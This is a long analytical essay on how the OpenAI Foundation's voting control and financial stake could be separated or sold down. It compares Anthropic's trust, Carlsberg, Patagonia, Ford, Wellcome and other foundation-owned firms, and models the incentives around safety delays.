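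There is no well-known case of the partners making Bosch give up a profitable product to protect the public. In 2019 German prosecutors fined the company €90 million for supervisory failures, after carmakers used its engine software to cheat on emissions tests. The partners stood to gain no dividends from selling that software, but that didn't prevent the failure. Voters without a financial stake can still run a company as a commercial business, as when Bosch announced 13,000 job cuts in September 2025.

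The charity, the Bosch Stiftung, has little influence over its own income. Bosch reinvests most of its profit, and the Stiftung can't vote for a larger dividend.

Patagonia, the American outdoor clothing company, adopted a similar split in 2022. Founder Yvon Chouinard and his family gave all the voting stock, 2% of the shares, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98% went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends the company's dividends on environmental causes. At the time, Patagonia was worth an estimated $3 billion and was expected to pay about $100 million a year in dividends.

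Patagonia's best-known sacrifices came before it separated voting control from the money. On Black Friday in 2016, for example, it gave away all of that day's sales, about $10 million. The family held both the votes and the money then, so the donation is evidence of what a committed owner will do but doesn't show what separation achieves. The family still chooses the trust's leaders and guides the nonprofit's giving, so much the same people influence both the votes and the money.

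The Carlsberg Foundation holds both voting control of the Danish brewer and a financial stake in it. Its five directors are academics whom the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters picks from its own members. The Foundation's charter once required it to own more than half of the brewer's capital. A 2007 change let the stake fall to a quarter as long as the Foundation kept a majority of the votes, which made it easier for Carlsberg to sell new shares and buy competitors.

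Carlsberg also gave up a large business for reasons beyond profit. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, it announced that it would leave Russia, where it was the leading brewer and earned about a tenth of its revenue. Heineken, a rival with a different ownership structure, announced its own exit the same day, and staying would have hurt both brands. The Carlsberg Foundation may therefore have had little to do with the decision, but its financial stake didn't prevent the exit.

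### Anthropic's trustees after the listing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most useful model for OpenAI, because its founders created it for a company that builds dangerous technology. It is a Delaware purpose trust that owns a single Class T share, which carries no claim on profits but elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, describes the trust as an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees".

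Anthropic went public in November 2026. The trust kept its four board seats, but the founders gained power over the other three. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders received one Class F share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects those three directors. Ordinary investors share the remaining 49.9%.

The Class F share has no claim on profits either, but the founders have a large financial stake through other shares. Each owns about 240 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Those shares were worth about $21 billion per founder at the November 20 closing price of $88.91, though the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. The founders' special vote ends once fewer than three of them have remained at the company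 for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

Anthropic has also put about 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund for charitable and similar spending. The fund's 846.8 million nonvoting shares were worth $75 billion at the same price. Anthropic calls this stock Class N, the same name OpenAI uses for the stock that appoints its directors. The fund resembles the money half of the Patagonia arrangement, except that it is Anthropic's own.

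No public record shows Anthropic's trustees stopping or delaying anything profitable. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They therefore work mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Anthropic suspended some training this year after safety incidents, but nothing public indicates that the trustees asked for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

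It is also unclear how well the trust could survive a serious conflict. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the listing, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on undisclosed terms. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), found no such override in the company's charter that October and concluded that it must be in the trust's private agreement. Mowshowitz reads the listing documents as letting the founders and employees, who own a great deal of Anthropic stock, together overrule the trustees, who own none.

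### Would voters with nothing at stake do the job?

An owner with money at risk has good reason to watch managers closely. Suppose a $10 million review of a computing contract would save OpenAI $400 million. The Foundation, with a quarter of the shares, would gain $100 million, so it should pay for the review. A trustee with no shares would gain nothing and might not bother.

A safety review can reverse this incentive. Suppose a $10 million investigation has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that takes six weeks to fix. On the earlier estimate, that delay would cost the Foundation 1.76% of its stake if OpenAI never made it up, or about $5.3 billion of a $300 billion stake. The expected cost of the delay is therefore about $530 million, on top of the $10 million for the investigation. An owner who cared only about money would want to know about the flaw only if fixing it cut the chance of losing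 the whole stake by at least 1.76 percentage points. The trustee again gains nothing either way, but has no financial reason to avoid the investigation.

The argument for a financial stake is strong for ordinary business oversight but weak for safety decisions in which the public bears most of the harm. Even for ordinary business, the Danish evidence suggests that directors who own no shares can do reasonably well.

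The risk that trustees won't use their power is still real, and Anthropic provides an example. In April 2026 the company announced that directors appointed by its trust had become a majority of the board, as Kingston, a business ethicist, noted in an online discussion. By October, according to loops, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties. By not filling the seat, the trustees had at least temporarily given up their majority, which was their main power.

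Accountability is harder to fix. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors and can serve any number of one-year terms. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* asks who will police them. Anthropic's lawyers have said that the company and large groups of its stockholders can sue. Stockholders might sue a trustee who harmed the company, but they have little reason to sue one who let it release an unsafe and profitable model. At OpenAI, the attorneys general could fill this gap if the voting body were a charity.

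Managers can also win over trustees without paying them in shares. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who might want to work for the company has a reason not to annoy its managers, though there is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's decisions. The trust must also give advance notice of new trustees to a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

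A body for OpenAI could reduce these risks by barring members from working for the company for, say, five years after they leave the body. Outside institutions could also choose some of the members, as the Danish academy does at Carlsberg. Members would need decent pay and their own technical staff, because unpaid volunteers who meet a few times a year would have to rely on whatever the company told them.

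Fried and Reiter worry more about overseers who do too much. Fortune (2026) reports that they prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's and identify one key difference: a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the trust. That power would protect investors from another Ben & Jerry's, but it would also let them remove overseers for being properly cautious.

OpenAI's other shareholders own roughly 74% to 78% of the company. If ending the voting body required 80% of all ordinary shares, they couldn't end it without the Foundation. That would be some protection, but the Foundation, with about $300 billion at stake, would then be deciding whether to dismiss the people slowing the company down. Requiring the attorneys general to agree as well would be safer.

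### Moving OpenAI's votes

The OpenAI Foundation's voting control is already partly separate from its financial stake, at least formally, because it could transfer its Class N stock and keep its ordinary shares. For now, one board controls both. The California Attorney General's memorandum shows what transferring the Class N stock to a second body would involve.

1. **The Foundation would have to agree.** Paragraph 2 leaves the decision to give up the Class N stock to the Foundation's board. Most of its directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be letting strangers decide whether to keep them there.
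2. **Lawyers would have to rewrite the vetoes.** Under paragraph 7, the company needs the Foundation's approval for a sale, a change of mission and several other decisions only "as long as" the Foundation holds Class N stock. If the company's charter doesn't attach these rights to the shares themselves, they could disappear in the transfer.
3. **The Foundation would have to notify the state.** Paragraph 19 requires at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, or to a charter amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors. It doesn't mention a transfer of Class N stock by name. But the stock appoints every director, so giving it to somebody else is very hard to describe as anything but a change of control.

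The notice requirement doesn't give the attorney general a veto, but the attorney general could demand more information, hire experts at the Foundation's expense and go to court. The notice doesn't count as filed until it is complete, which could extend the 21 days. Delaware's attorney general, who also reviewed the recapitalization, would surely want a say.

The new body would also need the Safety and Security Committee. Paragraph 9 makes it a committee of the Foundation, with a contractual right to approve the company's safety decisions. If the new body received only the Class N stock, the board that manages the endowment would keep the power to halt a release.

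Even with both, the new voters would not be fully secure, because they would inherit the exclusive right to appoint directors but not the exclusive right to remove them. Not For Private Gain identified the same weakness in the Foundation's own position.

A new charity with few donors would probably be a private foundation, and so subject to the 20% limit on voting stock. A purpose trust like Patagonia's might avoid that limit, but the Foundation would then be giving a very valuable charitable asset to an entity that isn't a charity.

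Reopening the agreement with the states to strengthen oversight could lead to weaker terms elsewhere in it. Fortune's article quotes a prediction that OpenAI might ask to have the agreement modified if its structure gets in the way of a listing.

### Moving the money instead

The Foundation could keep the Class N stock and the safety committee, and give its ordinary shares and warrant to a new charity that makes the grants. This looks simpler because the Foundation would still hold the Class N stock. Paragraphs 2 and 7 would therefore work as they do now, and the transfer would not by itself be a change of control under paragraph 19.

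The attorneys general would still want to examine a gift of about $300 billion. California agreed to the recapitalization partly because OpenAI represented it as financially fair to the nonprofit, and the gift would leave the nonprofit with almost nothing. But the money would remain charitable, so the states would have less reason to object to the gift than to a sale to private investors.

The new charity would probably be a private foundation too, but that status matters less for ordinary shares, because they don't elect directors. The charity would also be subject to the 5% payout rule, so its grants would be far larger than the Foundation's are now.

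The Foundation would need an income that doesn't depend on OpenAI. If it kept $1 billion and earned 4% on it, it could spend $40 million a year, enough for 100 employees at $400,000 each. Its lawyers would have to plan for the tax consequences, because interest on that scale could end the Foundation's status as a public charity and subject it to the limit on voting stock.

The grantmaking charity might also come into conflict with the company's directors. It would own far more than the 2% of stock needed to sue them for failing to balance stockholders' financial interests with the public benefit and the interests of others affected by the company, as Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation. The mission-only clause should protect directors from such a suit if they delay something for genuine safety reasons. On matters other than safety and security, the charity would have a reason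 to push for growth and the means to do it.

Either transfer would leave the pressure from employees and investors in place. A body with no endowment would have no grants to protect, but it would face the same threat of mass resignations that brought Altman back in 2023. It would still depend on a company that has to keep raising money.

### Smaller changes

The Foundation's board could get some of the benefit of separation without moving any shares, starting by appointing more directors who don't sit on the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", and shared directors do know more about the business. But Danish companies did best with one or two shared directors, and OpenAI has nine. Even so, separate directors would still be responsible for the same endowment.

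A director who fears that a $5.3 billion loss would breach a duty to the charity needs legal advice from somebody who doesn't work for the company. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the yearly training on duties that directors on both boards must take. A lawyer hired by the safety committee could confirm in writing that the directors may accept the loss.

The board could also bar the committee from seeing endowment figures. This would keep estimates of lost grants out of the papers members read before a decision, and stop program staff from lobbying them. If an estimate appeared in those papers anyway, the attorneys general would have written evidence of a breach, which is otherwise very hard to get. Members could still estimate the endowment by taking a quarter of OpenAI's reported valuation, and a listing would make the share price public.

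All of this depends on the full Foundation board, which decides who serves on the committee and does see the endowment figures. California must receive advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require advance notice of changes to the committee's membership. Members would be harder to replace for requesting an expensive delay if they had fixed terms and could be removed only for misconduct, after notice to both states.

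## Could the Foundation sell its OpenAI shares to escape the dependence?

The Foundation could depend less on OpenAI, without losing any votes, by selling ordinary shares and buying other investments. Investors call a gradual sale like this a sell-down. The Ford Foundation and the Wellcome Trust sold all their shares in the companies that had made them rich, while the Lilly Endowment and the Packard Foundation mostly kept theirs.

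### Two charities that sold

The Ford Foundation once owned about 88% of the Ford Motor Company's shares. In January 1956 it sold roughly a fifth of those shares to the public at $64.50 each, which raised about $658 million. It sold the rest gradually, finishing in 1974.

The Ford Foundation gave up no control by selling its Ford shares, because they carried no votes while it held them. The shares gained votes when the public bought them, and the Ford family kept 40% of the votes through its own class of stock. By the end of 1976, the foundation no longer needed the car company to do well. Henry Ford II, grandson of the company's founder, quit the foundation's board at that time, complaining that it did too little for the capitalist system that had funded it.

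The Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, had more to lose because it inherited all of the drugmaker Wellcome in 1936. In 1986 it listed the company in London, raising a little over £200 million and keeping about three-quarters of the shares. In 1992 it sold another 288 million shares at £8 each, for £2.3 billion, which cut its stake to about 40%.

In January 1995 the rival drugmaker Glaxo offered about £9 billion for the company, and the trust agreed to sell before Wellcome's managers could look for another buyer. The trust's 40% stake was worth about £3.6 billion in cash and Glaxo shares. Wellcome ceased to be an independent company, and thousands of jobs were cut. After the sale, the trust did very well as an ordinary investor and had about £37 billion by 2024.

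### Two that held on

The Lilly Endowment is an example of both the benefit and the risk of holding on to one company's shares. It had about $80 billion at the end of 2024, largely because Eli Lilly's diabetes and obesity drugs raised the value of its shares in the company. But Eli Lilly's share price fell by more than half between 2000 and 2009 and took about 18 years to regain its old high. A charity that had to sell in 2009 would have received less than half the 2000 price.

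The Packard Foundation's assets fell and did not recover. Most of them were shares in Hewlett-Packard (HP), the computer company that David Packard co-founded, and in a business that HP had spun off. The foundation's assets dropped from about $13 billion at the peak of the technology boom to roughly $5 billion in 2002. It cut its grants by more than half and laid off staff.

The Packard Foundation's HP shares also drew it into a corporate fight. When HP proposed to buy its competitor Compaq, the foundation owned about a tenth of HP, enough to put its grants at risk, and both sides wanted its votes. The foundation hired consultants to study the deal and then opposed it. Shareholders still approved the merger in March 2002, with about 51% of the vote.

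These four cases show how much a charity's future can depend on one company's luck. People remember them for their dramatic results, so they can't be used to judge whether selling pays on average.

### Why one volatile share is a problem for grants

Large swings in value reduce what a fund typically ends up with, even when the average return is the same. If a share rises 60% one year and falls 60% the next, its average return is zero, but $100 becomes $64. If it rises and falls by 15% instead, $100 becomes about $98.

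If a fund pays out a fixed fraction of its value each year, its typical (median) value after *T* years is about

starting value × e^((*m* − *q* − *σ*²/2) × *T*)

Here *m* is the average yearly return, *q* is the fraction paid out, and *σ* is the volatility. The next table shows the tenth year's grants for a fund that starts with $100, earns 8% on average and pays out 4%. The unlucky and lucky cases are the 10th and 90th percentiles.

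| Volatility | Unlucky | Typical | Lucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (a broad mix of investments) | $2.90 | $5.30 | $9.80 |
| 40% (one company) | $0.50 | $2.70 | $13.60 |
| 60% (one very volatile company) | $0.10 | $1.00 | $11.20 |

The average is about $6 in every row, but in the bottom row most of it comes from a few very large successes. The volatile share would have to return about 25% a year on average, instead of 8%, for the typical result in that row to match the top row. Someone who expects OpenAI to return that much can reasonably prefer to hold the shares.

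Promising fixed amounts of money makes the problem worse. Say a charity owns 100 shares worth $1 each and owes a laboratory $10 a year. If the price halves for a year, the charity must sell 20 shares instead of 10 to pay the laboratory, and it doesn't get the extra 10 back when the price recovers. This would have little effect on the OpenAI Foundation at its present rate of giving, but the effect would be noticeable at a 4% or 5% payout.

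### What the Foundation can sell without losing control

The Foundation can sell ordinary shares and stay in charge because its control rests on the Class N stock. The memorandum with the California Attorney General sets no minimum number of ordinary shares the Foundation must hold and doesn't list their sale among the events that require notice to the state. Unlike the Hershey trustees, the Foundation wouldn't have to put the company up for sale to diversify.

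The memorandum describes the company's charter but doesn't reproduce it, and a stock market listing could bring changes. Not For Private Gain found no amendments to the charter as of September 2026. It calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive a listing and any later rearrangement of the share classes.

The ordinary shares may also protect the Foundation's directors a little, because other shareholders have some power to remove them. Suppose a removal needs two-thirds of the ordinary shares. If the Foundation owns 25% and votes no, about 89% of the remaining shares would have to vote yes. If it sold half its stake, about 76% of the remaining shares would be enough. The Foundation could appoint replacements, so it would keep control, but investors could remove a strict director more easily.

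Tax law poses a more serious danger to the Foundation's control. If the Foundation sold shares and invested the proceeds, the income could turn it into a private foundation, and it might then have to give up most of its Class N votes. If it sold $30 billion of shares and bought bonds paying 4%, for example, it would need about $600 million a year in qualifying donations to pass the public support test.

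The Foundation could avoid this by choosing investments that pay little or no income, or by passing the proceeds to a separate grantmaking charity. Its lawyers would need to settle the matter before the first large sale.

### Private buyers

OpenAI's employees have already sold shares privately on a large scale. Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, named SoftBank, Thrive Capital and Dragoneer among the buyers. In August 2026 the company bought about $7 billion of staff shares, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

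A tenth of a $300 billion stake is $30 billion, more than four times the size of either sale. OpenAI sought the same amount for itself in September, before it had to lower the target. The Foundation would be competing with its own company for investors, and money paid to the Foundation wouldn't cover OpenAI's computing bills. "OpenAI doesn't have a lot of other places to look" for capital, the analyst Nate Elliott told Fortune (2026) when the company filed for its listing. Directors who sit on both boards would therefore have a reason to put off the Foundation's sale.

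OpenAI could buy the Foundation's shares as it bought its employees', but that would use up cash it badly needs. A fair price would also be hard to set. The August purchase valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and by mid-September investors were offering prices that valued it at $1.2 trillion, according to Dina. If the Foundation sold shares worth $30 billion at the higher valuation for the August price, it would give up almost $9 billion. If OpenAI paid too much, its other shareholders could complain.

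The charter may also restrict who can own the shares. Donovan, who works for a firm that sets up Delaware companies, mentions "compliance-oriented ownership restrictions" in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* but doesn't describe them.

### Selling after a listing

Ford and Wellcome both began their sales with a stock market listing, and an OpenAI listing would give the Foundation the same chance. It could sell shares in the offering, though they would compete with the new shares OpenAI wants to sell. Otherwise it would probably have to wait, because banks that run offerings usually make existing owners agree to a lock-up, a ban on selling that often lasts about six months. The wealth adviser Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026) warns OpenAI's employees about this delay. If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, the Foundation's first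 ordinary market sales might come in the second half.

US securities rules also limit sales by an owner that controls the company. Without a registered offering, such an owner can generally sell no more than 1% of the outstanding shares of that class in any three months, or the average weekly trading volume if that is higher. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, the 1% limit is about $12.5 billion a quarter, or $50 billion a year. Selling a tenth of the stake each year would stay within that limit.

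Inside information is a harder problem because the safety committee may know before the market does that it is about to halt a model, and the Foundation can't legally sell on that knowledge. Sellers usually solve this by setting the terms of future sales in a written plan while they have no such information.

A fixed plan would also weaken the signal that a sale sends to investors. If the charity that oversees OpenAI's safety suddenly sold $30 billion of shares, investors might wonder what it had learned about the next model. They could infer much less from a sale that the Foundation had announced two years earlier. If the first announcement still lowered the share price by 5%, the Foundation's whole stake would lose $15 billion on paper, but the loss on the $30 billion it sold that year would be only $1.5 billion, and the remaining shares could recover.

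### Insurance, gifts and the warrant

The Foundation could also keep its shares and hedge against a fall in their price by buying put options, which give their owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price. A one-year option to sell at 80% of today's price would cost about 11% of the share's value, based on the Black-Scholes formula used earlier for the warrant, with 60% volatility and a 4.5% interest rate. Protecting a $300 billion stake this way would cost about $33 billion a year, 33 times the grants planned for 2026. At 40% volatility, it would still cost about $16 billion.

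Banks are unlikely to insure a stake as large as the Foundation's against a fall in OpenAI's share price, especially because the Foundation can halt the company's products. It could buy the protection, stop a release and profit from the resulting fall. Smaller hedges might work after OpenAI goes public, but they are a poor substitute for selling shares.

The Foundation could give away shares without finding a buyer. Giving away about 8% of its stake would meet its entire $25 billion pledge and immediately reduce its dependence on OpenAI's valuation. But until the hospitals and laboratories that received the shares sold them, they would have their own financial reason to dislike a safety delay.

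OpenAI has not said whether the Foundation can sell the warrant or give it away. If it can't, selling only the ordinary shares would give the Foundation a financial reason to accept more risk. In the earlier choice between a steady plan and a bold one, a Foundation interested only in money would accept a 56% chance of ruin if it had 26% of the shares and a warrant over 10%. That figure would rise to 61% if it sold half the shares and kept the warrant, and to 71% if it had only 5% of the shares left.

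If the Foundation sold its shares but kept its warrant, it would have less money at stake in OpenAI but a stronger incentive to favor risky bets. A good plan for selling the shares would therefore also deal with the warrant, perhaps by exchanging it for ordinary shares that the Foundation could then sell.

### A tenth of the stake each year

Suppose the Foundation starts with $300 billion of shares, sells a tenth of the original number at the end of each year, and earns 6% a year on the proceeds. The table shows its position right after the fifth sale, ignoring the warrant, grants and selling costs.

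| Yearly change in OpenAI's share price | Endowment after five years | Part still in OpenAI | Endowment if it had sold nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | $142 billion | 35% | $98 billion |
| 0% | $319 billion | 47% | $300 billion |
| +16.6% | $593 billion | 55% | $647 billion |
| +40% | $1.31 trillion | 62% | $1.61 trillion |

After five years of steady selling, roughly half the endowment would still be in OpenAI shares. If the share price grew by 16.6% a year, the remaining shares would be worth $323 billion, more than the whole stake was worth at the start. A six-week delay that OpenAI never made up would then cost the Foundation $5.7 billion, compared with $5.3 billion today, but the loss would be about 1% of the endowment instead of 1.8%. The Foundation would also have $270 billion outside OpenAI, which no decision about the company's models could wipe out.

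The sell-down helps the Foundation most when OpenAI does badly. If the share price fell by 20% a year, the Foundation would end up 45% richer than if it had kept its shares. If the price rose by 40% a year, it would end up 19% poorer, but it would still have more money than any charity has ever had.

### Should it hold or sell?

Well before the recapitalization, Rose Chan Loui, the UCLA nonprofit law expert who later wrote about OpenAI with Aprill, hoped the nonprofit would receive cash as well as shares. If it couldn't sell the shares, it would have to wait for money to spend. Money for safety research and AI policy can probably achieve the most while people are still developing the technology, so a charity that gets its cash only once OpenAI is a mature business may act too late. Chan Loui also recognized that OpenAI had little cash to give.

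OpenAI's own description of the deal supports the case for selling soon. Taylor wrote at the closing that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Shares can fund most charitable work only after they are turned into cash. Yet *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026), which announced the $1 billion in giving in March 2026, mentions no plan to sell any.

The best argument for keeping the shares is that they will be worth most when the Foundation has the most to do. If OpenAI is hugely successful, many people may lose their jobs and the dangers of AI may grow, but the Foundation would have much more money to address both. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran calls this "mission hedging". An environmental charity, for instance, might own oil shares so that it has more money when there is more pollution to fight.

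A small example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a $1 share has an even chance of rising to $2 or becoming worthless, and a dollar of grants does *v* times as much good if OpenAI succeeds as if it fails. Holding produces an average benefit of

½ × 2*v* = *v*

while selling today and keeping the dollar produces

½ × *v* + ½ × 1

Holding is better only if *v* is greater than 1, meaning that a dollar does more good in the future where OpenAI succeeds. It may not, because the Foundation would have twice as much to give away, and it already struggles to spend a third of 1% of its wealth. OpenAI's employees and investors would also be richer, and some of them would give money away. A dollar might matter more now, when fewer people are paying for this work.

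The argument also leaves out the scenario that matters most for the Foundation's safety role, in which OpenAI builds a dangerous model and the committee has to stop it. AI would then be powerful enough to need urgent safety research, while OpenAI's shares might have lost half their value. A Foundation with $300 billion in OpenAI would have $150 billion left. If it had moved half into investments that didn't fall, it would have $225 billion. Knowing this before they voted should also make it easier for the directors to stop the model.

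A broad set of AI and computing shares could be a compromise. It would do well if AI in general succeeded, whether or not OpenAI did. But its value would probably fall if governments paused the whole industry, and holding it would make the Foundation a part-owner of OpenAI's rivals.

People who disagree about OpenAI's future should still agree on a first sale of $25 billion. The Foundation would sell about a twelfth of its stake and could then meet all its pledges so far, even if OpenAI went bankrupt the next day. If OpenAI instead makes the Foundation several times richer, the shares it sold will matter little. The case for a larger sale depends more on how much one expects from OpenAI, but the legal duty to diversify and the value of a financial reserve in a safety crisis both favor it.

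### An interest in the price on the day of the sale

A planned sale would create a new conflict of interest until it was complete. Suppose the Foundation intends to sell $30 billion of shares on June 1, and in May the committee considers halting a release. If the halt would lower the share price by 10% for a month, the Foundation would receive $3 billion less from the sale. An owner with no plan to sell would lose nothing once the price recovered. The Foundation would therefore have a financial reason to avoid the halt, as would an employee waiting to sell shares.

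Spreading out the sales removes most of this problem. If the Foundation sold $120 million of shares on each of about 250 trading days, a one-month fall of 10% would affect only 21 of those sales and cost about $250 million. An outside manager could run the plan under fixed instructions, so that the Foundation's board couldn't speed it up, slow it down or ask for a better price.
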